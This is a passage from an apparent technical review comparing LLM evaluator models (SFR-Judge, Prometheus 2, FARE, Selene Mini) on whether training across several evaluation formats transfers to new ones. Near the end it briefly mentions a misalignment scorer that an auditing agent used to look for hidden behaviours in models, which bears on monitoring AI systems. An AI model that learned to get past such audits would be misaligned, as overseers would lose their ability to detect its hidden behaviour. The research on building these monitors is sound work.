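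| Mistral-7B-Instruct, untrained | 68.7% | 0.49 | 77.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 69.0% | 0.58 | 43.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, untrained | 57.2% | 0.40 | 59.5% |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | 69.9% | 0.63 | 77.8% |
| SFR-Judge-8B | 80.9% | 0.68 | 85.4% |

OffsetBias, an evaluator built mainly to compare responses without being misled by features such as length, was about nine points better at comparisons than a Llama 3 model of the same size with no evaluator training. But its correlation for single ratings was only 0.27, against 0.49 for the Llama model, so its training seems to have damaged its scoring. Wang and colleagues note that OffsetBias's training data included some single ratings, so a lack of scores in the data is not the whole explanation.

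Prometheus-2-7B was trained to score and to compare, but not to give yes-or-no labels. Its accuracy on labels was 43.6%, about 34 points below that of Mistral-7B without evaluator training. On one of the two label benchmarks it was right only 38.6% of the time, which suggests unreadable answers or a bias toward one label more than poor judgement. The larger Prometheus 2 model, trained on the same data, did 18 points better than Mixtral without evaluator training. Training on two schemes therefore did not reliably prepare a model for a third, and the outcome depended heavily on the base model.

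These comparisons are rough because the trained evaluators used their own developers' templates, adapted where necessary, while the untrained models used prompts the SFR-Judge team wrote. The untrained Mistral-7B was also a slightly later version than the one Prometheus 2 was built on.

SFR-Judge's lead over its rivals has causes other than the mixture. It trained on 680,000 preference pairs, compared with 300,000 examples for Prometheus 2. It used DPO as well as SFT, and its 8-billion-parameter version started from Llama 3.1, a stronger base model. Its developers also ran the tests themselves. Its training data include the training sets for Prometheus and OffsetBias, and three of the 13 benchmarks came out with those two families of evaluators. Two of the three are comparison benchmarks, and without them SFR-Judge-8B's lead over the 2024 GPT-4o on comparisons falls from 4.1 points to 0.9.

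### New prompts for the same scheme

Wang and colleagues also gave SFR-Judge evaluation prompts not seen in training. On the seven comparison benchmarks, they used three versions: one general prompt for all the benchmarks, a separate prompt for each benchmark, and a prompt that first asks for the strengths and weaknesses of each response. The 8-billion-parameter evaluator averaged 80.9% with all three.

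Its untrained base model averaged 71.2%, 71.3% and 71.6% with the same prompts, so nearly all of the gain carried over. But the base model's scores hardly varied across these prompts either, and the prompts share most of their rules and the reply format. RewardBench's default prompt would be a harder test, because the untrained model averaged only 53.2% with it. The researchers report no figure for SFR-Judge with that prompt.

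The 12-billion-parameter model provides better evidence on output format. The base model's score fell to 27.5% when it was asked for strengths and weaknesses, because it often failed to reply in the required form, while the trained version scored 81.6%. Evaluator training made this model better at following a format, but it made JudgeLM and PandaLM worse. All of these tests used comparisons, so they do not show how SFR-Judge would handle a new evaluation scheme.

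### FARE

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, went further, training on 2.5 million examples across five tasks. Their FARE evaluators compare and score responses, find the first wrong step in a solution, and check answers with or without a reference. One version has 8 billion parameters and the other has 20 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active for each token.

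About 1.4 million of the examples came from existing datasets. These had too few examples of answer checking and difficult reasoning problems, so the researchers made more. For questions with known answers, they sampled up to 20 responses from each of several models and graded them against the answer key. For tool use, they took correct tool calls and inserted errors, such as a missing argument or the wrong type of input.

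The training method is SFT, but the model writes its own rationales instead of copying a teacher's. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of new examples in which each task has the same share as in the whole dataset. A third are always comparisons, for example.
2. Have the current model write four evaluations of each example.
3. Keep one evaluation with the right verdict, chosen at random, and drop the example if all four are wrong.
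4. Fine-tune the model on the evaluations it has kept, and use the new model in the next round.

This avoids the mismatch that Chiang and colleagues measured between a teacher's rationales and the model's own. However, lucky guesses pass the filter more often in comparisons than in scoring, so the filtered data can drift from the intended balance of tasks. A model that guessed at random would get at least one of four comparisons right 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), but at least one of four scores on a five-point scale only 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴).

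The researchers considered the ordinary Qwen3-8B hard to fine-tune further, so they built FARE-8B from the version before instruction tuning, which they first trained briefly on evaluations by a larger model. All scores in the table are percentages, and those for JudgeBench, ReasoningJudgeBench and When2Call are consistent accuracy.

| Benchmark | Task | Starting model | Qwen3-8B | FARE-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
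| JudgeBench | Comparison | 48.3 | 52.3 | 55.7 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | Comparison | 40.6 | 43.6 | 51.1 |
| PPE Correctness | Comparison | 60.5 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| RM-Bench | Comparison | 78.1 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| When2Call | Comparison | 59.7 | 64.8 | 80.3 |
| ProcessBench | First wrong step | 38.3 | 56.7 | 63.5 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | Check with reference | 72.6 | 70.9 | 78.4 |

FARE-8B beat its starting model on every benchmark. It also beat the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which a developer could use without any evaluator training, on five of the seven benchmarks, and trailed it by about a point on the other two. Among the comparison benchmarks, its lead over Qwen3-8B was largest on When2Call, which tests whether a model chooses correctly between calling a tool, asking a question and refusing. FARE's training data include preference pairs released with When2Call, so this lead is weak evidence of transfer.

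Single ratings made up the smallest part of FARE-8B's training data, which concentrated on reasoning. Even so, the model's ratings had correlations with human scores of 0.611 on FLASK and 0.616 on BiGGen Bench, two tests of general chat. SFR-Judge-8B, which was trained on more chat data, reached 0.52 and 0.59. (The paper gives FARE-8B's average as 0.591, but the two figures average 0.614.) Learning the other tasks may have helped with scoring, or Qwen3, the starting model, may already have been good at it. The paper gives no single-rating result for Qwen3, so it's unclear which.

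Xu and colleagues varied parts of the training recipe, but not the mixture of tasks. Presenting easier examples first within each round raised the ProcessBench score from 53.4% to 58.0% and hardly changed scores on the comparison benchmarks. They also varied the share of training examples that gave a verdict without a rationale, and settled on 40% for FARE-8B. It averaged 69.2% on the five comparison benchmarks when it gave only a verdict and 66.0% when it explained itself first. FARE-20B, however, scored 11 points lower on ProcessBench without reasoning. An evaluator can therefore learn both output formats and still do much better with one, and the better format depends on the model and the task.

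### Selene Mini's data selection

Selene Mini was trained on less data than either, about 577,000 examples, but its developers put more effort into choosing it. According to *Atla Selene Mini*, they ran a separate training experiment on each candidate dataset to decide whether to include it. They also used a reward model to discard weak examples from four of the largest datasets. For some datasets, filtering this way worked much better than keeping the same number of examples at random, but for others it made little difference.

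A model wrote two rationales for each example, one arguing for the correct verdict and one for a wrong verdict. The rationale failed to support its intended verdict in 0.8% of those written for correct verdicts, which the developers filtered out, and in 23.7% of those written for wrong verdicts.

Selene Mini averaged 0.756 across the three schemes on 11 benchmarks, ahead of SFR-Judge-8B at 0.749 and Llama-3.1-8B without evaluator training at 0.660. These averages mix correlations with accuracies, and the developers took SFR-Judge's results from the SFR-Judge paper. The lead of 0.007 is not convincing evidence that Selene Mini is better, because SFR-Judge-8B scored higher on seven of the 11 benchmarks and Selene Mini's lead comes mostly from larger margins on two single-rating benchmarks.

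The comparison with the base model is more useful because both evaluators started from it. Selene Mini gained the most on single ratings, where its correlation rose by between 0.13 and 0.24. It gained only about two points on the two label benchmarks, where the base model was already strong. On LFQA, in which experts compare long answers to difficult questions, the base model scored 73.0%, while Selene Mini and SFR-Judge-8B both scored about 69%. Broad training did not help in every domain, even though both evaluators had trained on hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

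Some of Selene Mini's gain carried over to specialist subjects. On questions about simulated conversations between a patient and a medical model, its agreement with experts was 74%, compared with 64% for the base model. On a set of answers about company finances, the figures were 71.7% and 66.4%.

### Has anyone varied the format alone?

None of these studies isolates the effect of varied formats. FARE has more tasks than SFR-Judge, but also more data, a different base model and a different training method. The ablations in SFR-Judge and FARE change the kinds of output or their order. Those in Selene Mini change which datasets are included, and so change the content too. Prometheus 2 holds the questions and responses fixed, but not the number of examples. FLAMe was tested on 53 held-out tasks, but most of them used familiar schemes.

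A proper test would give every model the same responses and the same number of training examples, vary only how many schemes those examples cover, and then test the models on a scheme none of them had seen. Until someone runs that test, it is safest for developers to train on each scheme they intend to use. There is little evidence that a wide mixture prepares an evaluator for schemes outside it, and Prometheus-2-7B's yes-or-no results give reason to doubt it.

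### The case for staying narrow

A developer who needs only one kind of verdict may not need a general evaluator. Skywork-Critic-8B only compares responses and was trained on fewer than 100,000 examples, while SFR-Judge-8B was trained on 680,000 preference pairs. Both started from the Llama 3.1 family, and they scored almost the same on RewardBench, 89.0% for Skywork-Critic-8B and 88.7% for SFR-Judge-8B. Skywork-Critic-8B scored four to five points lower on three other comparison benchmarks. SFR-Judge-8B's broader training may explain that gap, but its use of DPO and its extra data are equally plausible reasons.

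Several narrow evaluators can also work together. TinyJudge (ACL 2026) combines specialised models of about 0.6 billion parameters. *DecomposeRL* (2026) describes a similar design for a system that learns to check claims by asking questions about them. A 32-billion-parameter evaluator normally supplies five of the system's seven rewards. The smaller alternative is an encoder of about 400 million parameters with eight adapters, one for each judgement, such as whether a question can be answered or whether an answer is correct. Each adapter learned from between 1,200 and 250,000 of the large evaluator's past verdicts, and training all eight took about 24 hours on one data-centre GPU.

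*DecomposeRL* gives the small evaluator's size as 3.2 billion parameters, a tenth of the original, but this counts the encoder eight times. The adapters share one encoder, so the model in memory is about an eightieth of the original size. Each adapter has one fixed input format, so transfer between formats is hardly a problem. Changes in content are still a risk, because the adapters stay frozen while the system they reward keeps changing. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, evaluators that scored without reasoning failed under those conditions.

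Narrow evaluators also require their users to decide when they apply. The misalignment scorer described earlier gave an investigating agent little help in finding hidden behaviours. *A cheap specialist judge gets used by agents but fails to...* reports that the agent still consulted it in every audit, about seven times when use was optional and 16 times when the prompt required it. The scorer made the results worse where the agent was already doing well and did not reduce the overall cost.

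The evidence therefore best supports narrow training when the scheme, rubric and subject are fixed and the developer has labelled examples that match all three. Under those conditions, Zangooei and colleagues trained one adapter for each criterion, and the adapters gained 13 points on average. Training on a mixture of evaluation types is better when one evaluator has to serve several schemes or when users will write their own rubrics.

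A developer with little data can also take a general evaluator and train it further on one kind of evaluation. Wang and colleagues trained SFR-Judge-8B on 12,500 comparisons of answers based on supplied documents, and gave the same training to Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been trained as an evaluator. On a benchmark of such answers, SFR-Judge-8B reached 55.6% and Llama-3.1-8B reached 45.2%. SFR-Judge-8B lost little accuracy on the seven general comparison benchmarks, but they did not check whether it could still score single responses.
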